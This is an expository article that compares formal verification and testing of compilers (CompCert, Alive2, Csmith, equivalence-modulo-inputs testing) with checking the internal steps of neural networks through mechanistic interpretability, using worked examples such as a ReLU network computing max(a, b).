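# Checking the internal steps of neural networks with the methods of verified software

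## What it would mean to check a network's internal steps

Formal verification is the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. Someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must compute, and then proves that the program meets it on every input. The method has succeeded with compilers, which translate the code that programmers write into instructions that a processor can run. A compiler usually works in a series of small steps, and a mistake in any step can silently change what the program does. *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (Leroy, 2009) describes CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of C. Its verified part translates programs through eight intermediate languages. A machine-checked proof covers every step of that translation, so engineers can trust it to have semantic preservation, meaning that the compiled code behaves only as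 the source program allows.

A neural network also gets from input to output through many small steps, but these come from a training procedure rather than a programmer. The procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the network's outputs score well on examples. Developers mostly judge the result by running it on test cases. Whether they could instead check its internal steps, by proof or by systematic testing, depends partly on mathematics and partly on what there is to check the steps against.

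### Weights, layers and activations

The simplest kind of network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and produces a new list. To compute each new number, the layer multiplies the incoming numbers by fixed coefficients (the weights), adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and usually passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0, so ReLU(7) = 7 and ReLU(−2) = 0. Without a nonlinear function, a hundred layers could compute nothing more than a single layer could, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

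Each place in a layer that produces a number is a neuron, and the number it produces on a given run is an activation. The layers between the input and the output are hidden layers. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, which stay fixed once training ends, while the activations change with the input.

A network small enough to hold in the head has two inputs, a and b, and one hidden layer of three neurons:

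h1 = ReLU(a − b), h2 = ReLU(b), h3 = ReLU(−b), output = h1 + h2 − h3

With a = 3 and b = 5, a − b is −2, so h1 is 0. h2 is 5, h3 is 0, and the output is 5. With a = 9 and b = 2, h1 is 7 and h2 is 2, so the output is 9. The third neuron affects the output only when b is negative, as in the last row.

| a | b | h1 | h2 | h3 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 9 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
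| −1 | −4 | 3 | 0 | 4 | −1 |

The output is the larger of the two inputs each time. No number of test runs could establish that this holds for every pair of real numbers, but a short proof can. For any b, h2 − h3 equals b. If a is at least b, then h1 is a − b and the sum is a. If a is smaller, h1 is 0 and the sum is b. So the network computes max(a, b) for all real a and b.

*Towards Lower Bounds on the Depth of ReLU Neural Networks* (Hertrich, Basu and colleagues, 2021) uses this same network to introduce the question of how many layers a network needs to compute a given function. The paper also combines three copies of it to find the maximum of four numbers. Two copies each find the larger number in a pair, and the third finds the larger of their outputs.

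The key step also appears in networks that nobody designed. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of very small trained networks. One of them reads ten numbers, one at a time, and is trained to find the position of the second largest. The researchers found that one neuron approximately holds the largest of the earlier numbers (or 0, if all of them are negative), and that a second approximately holds the amount by which the newest number exceeds that maximum. The second neuron is h1 again, with the newest number as a and the maximum so far as b.

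### Transformers

Language models use a larger design, the transformer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it in a form suited to analyzing its parts. The input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding step turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each position then carries a running total, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its result. Attention layers move information between positions. For each position, they compute proportions over that position and the earlier ones, and mix in information from those positions in those proportions. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each position separately, using weighted sums and a nonlinear function as in the small network above. Finally, an unembedding step converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each token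 in the vocabulary. The token with the highest score is the model's top prediction for the next token.

A transformer can also take a maximum. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention layer and no MLP layers, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models got 99.92% of sequences right. The method the researchers found inside is quite different from the earlier network's and has no neuron like h1. The attention layer gives each number a share of attention that grows by a factor of about 3.4 for every unit of size, so the largest number dominates the mixture, which the layer then copies into the logits.

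### Weights as machine code

People who study the insides of networks often compare their work to reverse engineering software. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* defines mechanistic interpretability as working back from the learned weights to an algorithm that people can follow, much as one might recover source code from a compiled program. Chris Olah develops the comparison most fully in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022). He compares the parameters to the compiled program, the architecture to the machine that runs it, and the activations to the program's memory while it runs. He compares a neuron, or a direction in the space of activations, to a variable.

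The comparison with software gives a reason to look inside a network. A network that processes images or text has far too many possible inputs to test them all. So does an operating system, but engineers can still understand it because its code is a finite description of what it does on all those inputs. A network's parameters are also a finite description. Olah still thinks understanding a network this way should be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program.

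Much of the difficulty is in knowing what the variables stand for. An instruction such as y = x + 5 is hard to interpret without knowing what x and y represent, and compiled code usually has no variable names. The max(a, b) network has the same problem on a small scale. Its weights are 1, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1 for the hidden layer and 1, 1, −1 for the output, and its biases are all 0. Nothing in that list labels h1 as the excess of a over b, and no single neuron holds the value of b, which is h2 − h3.

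This problem is worse in larger networks. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, whereas most bytes of memory in ordinary software represent one thing each. A variable in a compiled program also has an address, but the residual stream has no preferred coordinates in which to look for one. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate its coordinates and adjust the surrounding weights to match without changing the model's behaviour.

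### The missing source program

The differences so far are of degree. The origin of the compiled code is a more serious problem for the comparison. A compiler starts from a source program in a language with a defined meaning, and Leroy stresses that every intermediate language needs a formal semantics too, because without one there is no defined meaning that a single step could be proved to preserve.

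Networks satisfy half of this requirement. Their operations are well defined, and Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, treat a network as a program in a small functional language whose basic operations are the layers. But a network has no source program. Training starts from a loss, a number that measures how bad the outputs are on the training examples, and ends with weights that make the loss small. Because the loss scores only the outputs on those examples, it places no direct requirement on intermediate activations and does not specify what the network should do on inputs unlike the examples.

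Anyone who wants to check the internal steps must therefore guess the source from the object code. Such a guess is a mechanistic interpretation: a human-readable account of the algorithm that the network carries out, tied to the network's parts. More than one guess will usually fit the outputs. *The Theoretical Expressiveness of Maxpooling* (2022) gives a different ReLU formula for the same function:

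max(a, b) = (ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) + a + b) / 2

With a = 3 and b = 5, this formula gives (0 + 2 + 8) / 2, which is 5 again, but the intermediate values 2 and 8 occur nowhere in the three-neuron network. Even with a fixed formula, the scale of the intermediate values is arbitrary. Doubling the weights into h1 and halving the weight out of it changes h1's value on many inputs but never changes the output.

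A trained network may also have no source program that it matches exactly. CompCert's proof rules out any departure from the source program, but some departure is normal for a trained network. ARC studied a 432-parameter network trained to find the second largest number. It is right on 95.3% of its inputs, so a program that always found the second largest number would disagree with it about one time in twenty. The largest network that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. The tasks of these networks can at least be specified in a sentence, but no one has done that for everything a language model does.

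### Three things one might check

Calling a network correct can mean that its output is right, that it uses the algorithm someone claims to have found inside it, or that the program running on the hardware matches the mathematics on paper. A network can pass any one of these checks and fail another.

Checking a network's output requires a specification and some way of covering the inputs, but it may not require looking inside the network. Gross and colleagues could run one of their transformers on every possible sequence of four numbers, about 16.8 million in total, to learn its exact accuracy while treating it as a black box. They chose sequences of four because longer ones would have made this infeasible. Inspecting the internal steps is attractive partly because it might give guarantees about outputs when there are too many inputs to run.

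Correct outputs are weak evidence about which algorithm a network uses. The obvious way to compute the maximum of six numbers is a knockout tournament of pairwise comparisons, which takes three hidden layers. *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum of Six Numbers* (Myrisiotis, 2026) gives a network that needs only two, with 17 neurons in one and 41 in the other. The network arranges the six inputs around a hexagon and takes the maximum of each pair that lies one or two places apart. It then adds and subtracts the absolute values of 39 combinations of those maxima, so that everything cancels except the overall maximum. A computer search found the formula, and Myrisiotis then proved by hand that it holds for all real inputs. Someone who explained this network as a knockout tournament would predict every output correctly but be wrong about everything after the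 first layer.

ARC's researchers ran into this gap in practice. Using what they had learned from a few neurons of the 432-parameter network, they built a network by hand that does the same task with 99% accuracy. They could not match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in their own, and they do not consider their network an explanation of the trained one. Palumbo and colleagues explicitly require an interpretation to agree with the network at each internal step as well as at the output. They also complain that researchers have so far judged interpretations by ad hoc standards.

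A description can also fit a network's steps well when the network's output is wrong. Suppose the max(a, b) network had learned a weight of 0.9 on h1 instead of 1. "Take b and add the excess of a over b" would still describe its steps quite well, but for a = 9 and b = 2 the output would be 8.3 instead of 9.

The proof that h1 + h2 − h3 equals max(a, b) assumed real numbers, but computers store numbers to a limited precision. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the representable numbers around 100 million lie 8 apart. Suppose a = 1 and b = −100,000,000. The exact value of a − b is 100,000,001, but the computer rounds this to 100,000,000, which becomes h1. Since h2 is 0 and h3 is 100,000,000, the output is 0, but the correct answer is 1. The error comes from rounding; the algebra and the account of what each neuron does are correct. Gross and colleagues therefore handle the difference between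 floating-point and real numbers in a separate part of their proofs.

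## How compilers are proved correct and tested

A compiler could also use the small network's formula for the larger of two numbers, b + ReLU(a − b). ReLU(x) is max(x, 0), and a processor might compare a number with 0 faster than it compares two variables. Suppose an optimizer therefore replaces max(a, b) with b + max(a − b, 0) wherever it can. The same short proof as before shows that this is always right over the integers. But the processor stores each integer in 32 bits, which can hold only the numbers from −2147483648 to 2147483647, and a result past either end wraps around to the other.

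If a = 2147483647 and b = −1, the exact value of a − b is 2147483648. This is one more than the largest signed 32-bit integer, so the processor gets −2147483648. The larger of that and 0 is 0, so the compiled program returns −1 + 0 = −1 instead of 2147483647. The program returns a wrong answer exactly when a − b falls outside the 32-bit range, so a program that only compares small numbers would run for years without showing the fault.

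### Proving the compiler correct once

The most thorough remedy is to prove, before anyone uses the compiler, that it translates every program correctly. Leroy traces the idea back to a 1967 proof about compiling arithmetic expressions. For CompCert he had to say exactly what "correctly" means. A program's behaviour, in his definition, is whether it ends, runs forever or "goes wrong" (by reading outside an array, for instance), together with the record of its inputs and outputs. It would be too strict to require that source and compiled code always behave identically. If a source program divides by zero and never uses the result, a compiler may delete the division, and then the compiled code no longer crashes. CompCert's theorem allows for this:

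Whenever the compiler turns a source program S into compiled code C, and S has a behaviour B that is not "going wrong", C also has behaviour B.

The theorem applies only if the source program has no undefined behavior and the compiler produces code without reporting an error. A compiler that rejected every program would therefore satisfy it.

CompCert compiles C to assembly code in 14 passes, and each pass has its own proof that it preserves the program's meaning. If two consecutive passes each preserve meaning, then so does running one after the other. Several of CompCert's intermediate languages differ only slightly from their neighbours, because Leroy found it easier to verify many small changes of language than a few large ones.

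The usual correctness proof for a single pass is a simulation diagram. The proof defines a relation between states of the source program and states of the target program, where a state is the position in the code and the contents of registers and memory at one moment in a run. It then shows that whenever the source program takes a step, the target program can take a step or series of steps from the related state, with the same input and output, and reach a state related to the source's new one. If the two programs also start in related states, their whole runs match, however long they are.

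Register allocation is a good example. Before this pass, a program can use as many temporary variables as it likes. The pass assigns them to the processor's few registers, so several temporaries have to share. Here is b + max(a − b, 0) for a = 9 and b = 2, with b in register R2 and everything else in R1:

| Step | Temporaries the program still needs | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | a = 9, b = 2 | 9 | 2 |
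| t = a − b | t = 7, b = 2 | 7 | 2 |
| u = max(t, 0) | u = 7, b = 2 | 7 | 2 |
| v = b + u | v = 9 | 9 | 2 |

CompCert's relation requires a temporary to equal the contents of its register only while the program may still read the temporary's current value. Requiring equality at all times would fail after one step, when a is still 9 but R1 holds 7. Nothing reads a after the subtraction, so its register can safely be overwritten. Finding the right relation is most of the intellectual work in such a proof, and Leroy calls the rest a routine inspection of each kind of instruction.

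CompCert's definition of C specifies the result of signed arithmetic on overflow, which the C standard leaves undefined. A proof of the faulty max rule would have to show that both expressions give the same value under that definition, and it would fail in the case where a − b overflows.

The CompCert compiler and its proof are together 42,000 lines of Coq, a language for writing programs and machine-checked proofs, and took about three person-years of work. Of those lines, 14% define the compiler's algorithms, 10% define the languages, and 76% are proof. On a small set of benchmarks, the code CompCert produced ran only 12% slower on average than code from the standard compiler GCC at its second optimization level.

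### Checking each compilation separately

Few compilers are written with a proof in mind. LLVM, which compiles C, Rust, Swift and other languages, has about 2.6 million lines of C++, and Lopes, Lee and colleagues consider a full proof of it still impractical (*Alive2*, 2021). Translation validation, which Amir Pnueli and colleagues proposed in 1998, checks each compilation instead of proving the compiler correct. A separate program, the validator, compares the source and target and accepts the result only if it can establish that they match. No validator can decide this for every pair of programs, so any validator will have to reject some correct translations.

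A validator can be much simpler than the compiler it checks. Necula (2000), in *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler*, built one for GCC that compares the program before and after each pass. It uses a few heuristics to work out what the optimizer did, with no help from the optimizer itself. Necula tried it on the compilation of GCC itself and the Linux kernel, and reports that building a practical validator takes about as much effort as writing one compiler pass.

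An unproved compiler combined with a validator that has been proved correct is as trustworthy as a verified compiler. CompCert uses this method for register allocation, which it treats as colouring a graph. Each point is a temporary, each colour is a register, and two points are connected if the program needs both temporaries at the same time. Connected points must get different colours. A good colouring is hard to find but easy to check, so CompCert leaves the search to unproved code. A small proved checker then confirms that no two connected temporaries share a register, and compilation stops if the check fails. In the table above, the checker would reject any assignment that put both a and b in R1.

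Alive2 is a validator for LLVM's optimizations. It works on LLVM's intermediate representation, the language in which the compiler does most of its optimizing, and checks one function at a time. For the max rule, it would produce a formula that is true for any 32-bit numbers a and b that make max(a, b) differ from b + max(a − b, 0), when each operation wraps around as the processor's does. It would then pass the formula to Z3, an automatic solver that represents integers as strings of bits. Z3 could return a = 2147483647, b = −1, or any other pair for which a − b overflows. If Z3 showed instead that the two expressions never differed, the rule would be proved for all 2^64 pairs, which would take almost 600 years to test at a billion per second.

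Alive2 tests for refinement rather than equality, which means that the target may do only what the source allows. Lopes and Regehr explain in *Alive2 Part 1* that compilers often change the meaning of code in permitted ways. The max rule shows why the direction of the change matters. Signed overflow is undefined in C, so C does not guarantee any particular answer for b + max(a − b, 0) when a − b overflows. A compiler may therefore replace this expression with max(a, b), which gives the same answer wherever the original had one. The reverse replacement is a bug because a − b can overflow where max(a, b) had a defined answer.

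Alive2 found a similar bug in LLVM. To add four 8-bit numbers with fewer instructions, the optimizer regrouped a + b + c + d as (a + c) + (b + d), but kept a flag that makes the result meaningless if any addition overflows. With 100, −100, 100 and −100, the running totals in the original order are 0, 100 and 0. After regrouping, the first sum is 200, which overflows because an 8-bit signed number cannot go above 127. Removing the flag fixed the bug.

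That was one of 47 bugs that Lopes and colleagues reported after running Alive2 on LLVM's own unit tests. LLVM's developers and the researchers had fixed 28 of them by the time of publication. LLVM normally passed these tests, which only compared the optimizer's output with the text a developer expected, and in some cases that text was wrong.

The results on whole applications were weaker. When LLVM compiled the database program SQLite, its optimizations changed about 12,200 functions in ways that Alive2 could try to check. Alive2 proved 2,314 of the changes correct, fewer than one in five, and found 38 violations. Another 2,102 ran out of time, and 7,543 used features that Alive2 did not support. Alive2 also checks loops only up to a chosen number of iterations, so a change that passes may still contain mistakes that appear only after more iterations. When the researchers tried Alive2 on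 36 bugs that other people had reported, it found 29.

### Certificates and the trusted base

A validator has to establish why a translation is correct. With proof-carrying code, the code producer's compiler does that work instead and outputs a proof along with the code. The user runs a checker to confirm the proof before running the code. Such a proof is a certificate, which is evidence from an untrusted source that a small trusted program can check. For example, the factors 83 and 97 are a certificate that 8,051 is not prime. They take some searching to find, but anyone can check them with one multiplication.

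The user needs to trust only the checker, not the producer or the producer's compiler. However, the certificate may prove much less than semantic preservation. In Leroy's account, it usually proves that the code meets some stated specification, such as never accessing memory it shouldn't. The faulty max code would pass that memory check, because returning −1 is memory-safe.

The trusted base is everything that has to be correct for a guarantee to hold, and no method gets rid of it entirely. Coq keeps its own trusted base small by recording each proof, however the user found it, as a detailed certificate that a small kernel checks again. CompCert's guarantee still depends on Coq, on the tools that turn the Coq code into a running program, and on the parser, assembler and linker, which had no proofs when Leroy wrote. It also depends on the definitions of C and of the assembly language, which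 Leroy considers perhaps the most delicate part. A proof can only show that the compiler agrees with these definitions, so someone has to judge whether the definitions agree with the C standard and the actual processor.

Alive2's base is larger. It contains about 23,000 lines of Alive2's own C++, LLVM's code for reading programs, and the solver Z3. Lopes and colleagues ran into six soundness bugs in Z3 while developing Alive2. A soundness bug can make a solver give a wrong answer, so a validator that relies on the solver could approve a bad translation.

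### Testing with random programs

Testing a compiler doesn't require a proof, but it does require a way to recognize wrong output. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, used differential testing, which compares the results of several compilers on the same program. Their tool, Csmith, generates a random C program that ends by printing a checksum of its variables. The researchers compile it with each compiler, run the resulting programs and compare the checksums. If the checksums differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and with three or more compilers a majority vote usually identifies which.

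Most of the difficulty is in writing random programs that have only one correct output. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where a compiler may choose among several options. If a program depends on any of these, its output can differ between two correct compilers. Csmith is 40,000 lines long, and most of its complexity comes from analyzing each program while writing it, to avoid these behaviours. It also adds safety checks to the programs.

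To expose the max rule, Csmith would have to generate a program that takes the maximum of two numbers, a and b, in a form the optimizer recognizes. The numbers would have to be far enough apart, and the result would have to affect the checksum. The faulty compiler would then compute −1 where the others computed 2147483647. The chance of exposing the rule depends on how the tester picks the numbers. If a and b are independent and uniform over all 32-bit integers, a − b overflows for exactly a quarter of all pairs, and a few tries would be enough. If both lie between −1000 and 1000, a − b never overflows, so the tests cannot expose the rule however many are run.

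In three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 compiler bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. One version of GCC miscompiled a comparison of two small integers, so that 1 was treated as greater than 255.

They also put a lot of effort into CompCert, and what they found there is probably the best evidence on what a proof is worth. CompCert did contain bugs. Six were in its front end, which had no proof at the time, and made it silently produce wrong code. In one case a test of whether −1 is at most 0 or 1 came out false. Two more bugs came from the definition of the assembly language, which failed to state that a certain field in an instruction holds only 16 bits. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction with a number too large for the field, and did. The proof was valid, but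 the definition it relied on was incomplete. (The assembler rejected these instructions, so this error at least was not silent.)

Csmith found no wrong-code errors in CompCert's proved passes between the front end and the assembly code after about six years of processor time. Every other compiler had bugs in those passes. This result doesn't prove that CompCert's passes have no such errors, but Csmith had found them in commercial compilers within a few hours. Leroy's team responded to the front-end bugs by extending the proof to more of the front end.

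Differential testing needs several compilers for the same language. *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs* (Le, Afshari and Su, 2014) describes a way to test a single compiler. The method runs a program on a chosen set of inputs, records which statements execute, and deletes some of the statements that did not. The new program may behave differently on other inputs, but on the chosen ones it must do exactly what the original did. If the compiled versions give different outputs on those inputs, the compiler has a bug.

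Deleting code that never runs on the testers' chosen inputs can expose a bug because the compiler has to optimize the program for all inputs, so the unused code affects how it optimizes the rest. In one case, the original program contained a function that was too long for LLVM's C compiler to copy into the place that called it. The deletions made the function short enough to copy, and the compiler then applied two incompatible optimizations that it had not previously combined on this code. Testers could expose the error in the max rule in the same way. If the optimizer applied the rule only in short functions, a long function could compute max(2147483647, −1) correctly but start returning −1 once enough unused code was deleted.

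Le and colleagues' tool, Orion, has only about 1,500 lines of code. In eleven months it found 147 confirmed bugs in GCC and LLVM, 95 of which were cases of wrong code rather than crashes or slow compilation. None of its starting programs, most of which came from Csmith, had triggered a bug before the deletions. The researchers also tested CompCert, though less heavily, and found a few problems in its front end but none in the verified parts.

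Later work has looked for better ways to make equivalent programs. Sun and Su (2016), in *Finding compiler bugs via live code mutation*, moved from changing unexecuted code to changing code that runs. *Compiler Optimization Testing Based on Optimization-Guided Equivalence Transformations* (2025) uses the compiler's own optimizations to guide the changes, because studies of GCC and LLVM have found more errors in the optimization phase than in other passes. Despite years of successful bug-hunting, both compilers still need testing, and nobody has proved either one correct.

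### What the methods presuppose

All of these methods need a definition of what the source program means. Without one, the question of whether the max rule is a bug has no answer. LLVM had this problem because its manual was vague about how one common instruction, which picks between two values, should treat a meaningless input. Lopes and colleagues counted at least five possible readings and found that different parts of the compiler used different ones, which led to miscompiled programs. They had to get the developers to agree on one reading before a proof could help.

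Compiler proofs also need a written definition of what the target code does. CompCert's proof missed a bug because its definition omitted the size limit of a 16-bit field. Testers don't need a written definition because they run the compiled code on a processor and observe the results, but this covers only the inputs they try.

Both proofs and tests also need a relation between the states of the two programs that defines when they match. Testers only require the printed outputs to be equal. The relation can be harder to find for a proof about internal steps. In register allocation, for example, the obvious relation does not hold, and the correct one depends on what the program will read later.

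Finally, the steps must be small enough to check separately. Each CompCert pass took between 1,500 and 3,000 lines of Coq to specify and prove. Lopes and colleagues sometimes checked several LLVM passes together to save time, which they warn can hide a bug if a later pass undoes an earlier mistake. Testing can treat the whole compiler as one step, but a failed test must then be traced back to its cause. Yang and colleagues had no automatic way to do this, so they could measure how often a compiler produced wrong code but not how many separate bugs were responsible.

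A trained network divides naturally into steps at its layers, but anyone checking those steps has to supply both the relation and the missing source meaning.

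## Writing down what an internal step computes

Palumbo and colleagues adapt the relation between matching states from compiler proofs to neural networks. The trained network takes the place of the compiled code, and a mechanistic interpretation takes the place of the missing source program. They divide the network and the interpretation into the same number of steps and connect them with two kinds of map. An abstraction map turns the activations after a step into the human-readable values they supposedly represent. A concretization map turns readable values back into activations.

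The max(a, b) network has two steps: it computes three neurons, then combines them. The matching interpretation first works out the excess of a over b (0 if a is smaller) and keeps b as a base, then adds the two. Between the steps, the maps are:

abstraction: excess = h1, base = h2 − h3

concretization: h1 = excess, h2 = ReLU(base), h3 = ReLU(−base)

For a = 9 and b = 2, the activations are 7, 2 and 0. The abstraction map turns them into an excess of 7 and a base of 2, the same values the interpretation gives directly from the inputs. The concretization map turns these back into 7, 2 and 0. It would not recover activations of 7, 5 and 3, which also give an excess of 7 and a base of 2, but the network never produces those because h2 and h3 cannot both be positive.

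### Four conditions on an interpretation

N is the network and P is the interpretation, each with n steps. N[1..i] is the first i steps of the network, N[i+1..n] is the rest, and Pᵢ is step i of the interpretation alone. The maps after step i are αᵢ (abstraction) and γᵢ (concretization), and α₀ translates the input. The input x comes at random from a stated distribution. Palumbo and colleagues require four conditions to hold for every i with probability at least 1 − ε, so ε is the failure rate they allow.

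Prefix equivalence means that the network and the interpretation, both started from the input, agree after step i:

Pr[ αᵢ(N[1..i](x)) = P[1..i](α₀(x)) ] ≥ 1 − ε

Component equivalence concerns a single step. Step i of the interpretation starts from values read off the network's own activations, and its result must agree with the network's next activations:

Pr[ αᵢ(N[1..i](x)) = Pᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(N[1..i−1](x))) ] ≥ 1 − ε

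Prefix replaceability concerns the final output. The interpretation carries out the first i steps, the concretization map turns the result into activations, and the network finishes the run. The output must be the same as before:

Pr[ N(x) = N[i+1..n](γᵢ(P[1..i](α₀(x)))) ] ≥ 1 − ε

Component replaceability is the same test with only step i replaced:

Pr[ N(x) = N[i+1..n](γᵢ(Pᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(N[1..i−1](x))))) ] ≥ 1 − ε

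In exact arithmetic, the max(a, b) network meets all four conditions with ε = 0. If the weight on h1 were 0.999 instead of 1, the output would fail to match whenever a is greater than b, because the conditions count every mismatch, however small. The interpretation's values therefore have to be discrete, such as true or false, and anyone who works with continuous values has to decide how to round them.

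### A network that solves logic problems

Palumbo and colleagues tested the conditions on a small transformer they had trained on 2-SAT, a standard problem in logic. The input is a formula such as (x0 or x1) and (x1 or not x2). Each bracketed part is a clause, and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. The formulas had ten clauses and at most five variables. The network has two blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer. After training on 1.2 million formulas, it got 99.76% of test formulas right.

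The researchers interpret the first block as a parser. At the second variable of each clause, most of the attention goes to that variable and the one before it, so the block collects the clause in one place. The second block tests assignments of true and false by brute force, which is feasible because five variables allow only 32 assignments. Just 34 of the 512 neurons in the last hidden layer have a noticeable effect on the answer, and each responds to formulas that particular assignments satisfy. The last step is roughly a logical OR, because strong activity in any one of the 34 neurons is enough to produce the answer "satisfiable".

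The researchers described these neurons in two ways. In the simpler version, each neuron has a list of assignments and is on if any of them satisfies the formula. Neuron 36's list has one assignment, in which the first two variables are true and the other three are false. The second version uses decision trees fitted to the neurons' behaviour, and these trees can contain exceptions. In the tree for neuron 36, the neuron is on if the same assignment satisfies the formula, unless the formula is also true when only the second and fourth variables are true.

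The results are below. A lower ε is better, and the two versions share the same parser.

| Part of the interpretation | Comparison | ε, decision trees | ε, simpler version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsed clauses | internal values | 0.0000374 | 0.0000374 |
| Parsed clauses | effect on output | 0.0418 | 0.0418 |
| 34 hidden neurons | internal values | 0.182 | 0.309 |
| 34 hidden neurons | effect on output | 0.0128 | 0.00290 |

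The parser's internal values match almost perfectly if (x0 or x1) and (x1 or x0) count as the same clause. Ignoring the order is reasonable, since order makes no difference to the logic and little to the second block, but ε jumps to 0.849 if the order has to match too.

The decision trees describe the hidden neurons more accurately than the simpler version does. They get at least one of the 34 neurons wrong on about 18% of formulas, compared with about 31% for the simpler version. Yet the simpler version affects the output less when it replaces the network's own computation, so a comparison of outputs alone would favor the less accurate description. The OR at the end probably explains the smaller effect on the output. A satisfiable formula needs only one active neuron, so switching on too many does no harm, but an exception in a decision tree can switch off the one that was needed. For an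 unsatisfiable formula, the simpler version switches on no neurons.

The OR is itself a simplification. The abstraction map counts a neuron as on if its activation is above 0.5, but the concretization map has to set the activation of an "on" neuron to 2 to get these results. Without this amplification, the replacement changes the answer on about 25% of formulas with the decision trees and 13.5% with the simpler version. The real network may need the activations of several moderately active neurons to add up.

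### From single steps to the whole chain

The ε values are statistical estimates. Each test formula either meets a condition or violates it, so the number of violations follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. Palumbo and colleagues report the upper end of a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard way to bound an unknown probability from such a count. If m tests produce no violations, the bound is about 3/m. The parser had no violations in 80,000 tests, which gives a bound of 0.0000374. This is good evidence about formulas generated in the same way, but not about other inputs.

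Statistical checks also combine less well than proofs like CompCert's, whose guarantee does not weaken as steps are added. Suppose that each step of an interpretation meets component equivalence with ε = 0.01. The chance that at least one step has failed after i steps could be as high as i × 0.01. After 100 steps, this bound reaches 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Even if the failures were independent, the guaranteed chance that every step is right would fall to 0.99^100, or about 37%. The researchers could derive a bound for replaceability only by assuming that every step of the network is invertible and that the concretization map exactly undoes the abstraction map.

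Component checks miss accumulated errors because each one starts again from the network's own activations. To show this, the researchers damaged their parser so that it replaced each clause with a random one 1% of the time, which corrupts nearly one formula in ten. At the final step, ε for component equivalence stayed at 0.00433, but ε for prefix equivalence rose from 0.0128 to 0.0315. This is still well below the ε of 0.0955 at the damaged parser, because a wrong clause often leaves the answer unchanged. Adding up worst-case errors can therefore make an interpretation look much less reliable than it is, while running the whole chain measures the error directly.

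### Addition on a clock

Palumbo and colleagues also tested an interpretation that Neel Nanda and others had published in 2023. It concerns a transformer with one block that adds two numbers modulo 113, which means that the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The algorithm treats numbers as angles, much as a clock face does with hours:

1. Represent a and b by sin(wa), cos(wa), sin(wb) and cos(wb), at five frequencies w = 2πk/113, where k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52.
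2. Combine these to get the sine and cosine of w(a + b). For example, cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c from 0 to 112, add up cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies, and choose the c with the largest total.

If a = 100 and b = 50, the right answer is 37. With c = 37, a + b − c is 113, so every angle is a whole number of turns and all five cosines equal 1. A wrong answer can give a cosine close to 1 at one frequency, but not at all five. For example, with c = 45, the cosine is 0.998 for k = 14 but −0.99 for k = 35.

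Nanda and colleagues had given evidence for the individual steps, but not for the whole chain. The results of the new tests depended on the rounding. When Palumbo's team rounded the values after the second step to one decimal place, ε was 1 for both equivalence conditions, the worst possible result. Only one of these ten values (a sine and a cosine at each frequency) has to round differently to cause a failure, but one decimal place isn't a demanding standard for numbers between −1 and 1.

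Another rule treats two states as equal if they have identical effects on the rest of the network and on the rest of the interpretation. With this rule, ε was 0.000335, which corresponds to no mismatches in about 8,900 tests. But an internal check that depends on later effects adds much less to a check of the output, a trade-off the researchers acknowledge. Together, the two results suggest that the network's values are close enough to these sines and cosines to produce the right answer, but do not represent them exactly.

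### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is an older definition of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. Atticus Geiger and colleagues propose it as a foundation for the whole field in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). The algorithm is a graph of variables, each of which depends on earlier ones. An intervention on the algorithm fixes a variable at a chosen value, and the matching intervention on the network overwrites some activations during a run. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if matching interventions always have matching results.

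In the constructive form of the definition, which Beckers and Halpern introduced in 2019, each variable has its own block of neurons, and a map turns the block's activations into the variable's value. The blocks do not overlap, and some neurons may belong to no block. The blocks matter because agreement under interventions is not enough to establish where the network represents each variable, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out.

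Researchers usually take the new value from a second run. For any two inputs x and y, the following must hold:

N(x, with the block's activations from y) = P(x, with the variable's value from y)

In the max(a, b) network, h1 is the block for the excess, and h2 and h3 together are the block for the base. Let input x be a = 3, b = 5, and let input y be a = 9, b = 2. The excess on y is 7, so if the algorithm runs on x with the excess from y, it returns 5 + 7 = 12. If the network runs on x with h1 overwritten with 7, it returns 7 + 5 − 0, which is also 12.

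The definition can also rule out an algorithm. The alternative formula for max(a, b) uses the sum a + b as an intermediate value. But the network's activations are 0, 5 and 0 both for a = 3, b = 5 and for a = 1, b = 5, so no map can recover the sum from them.

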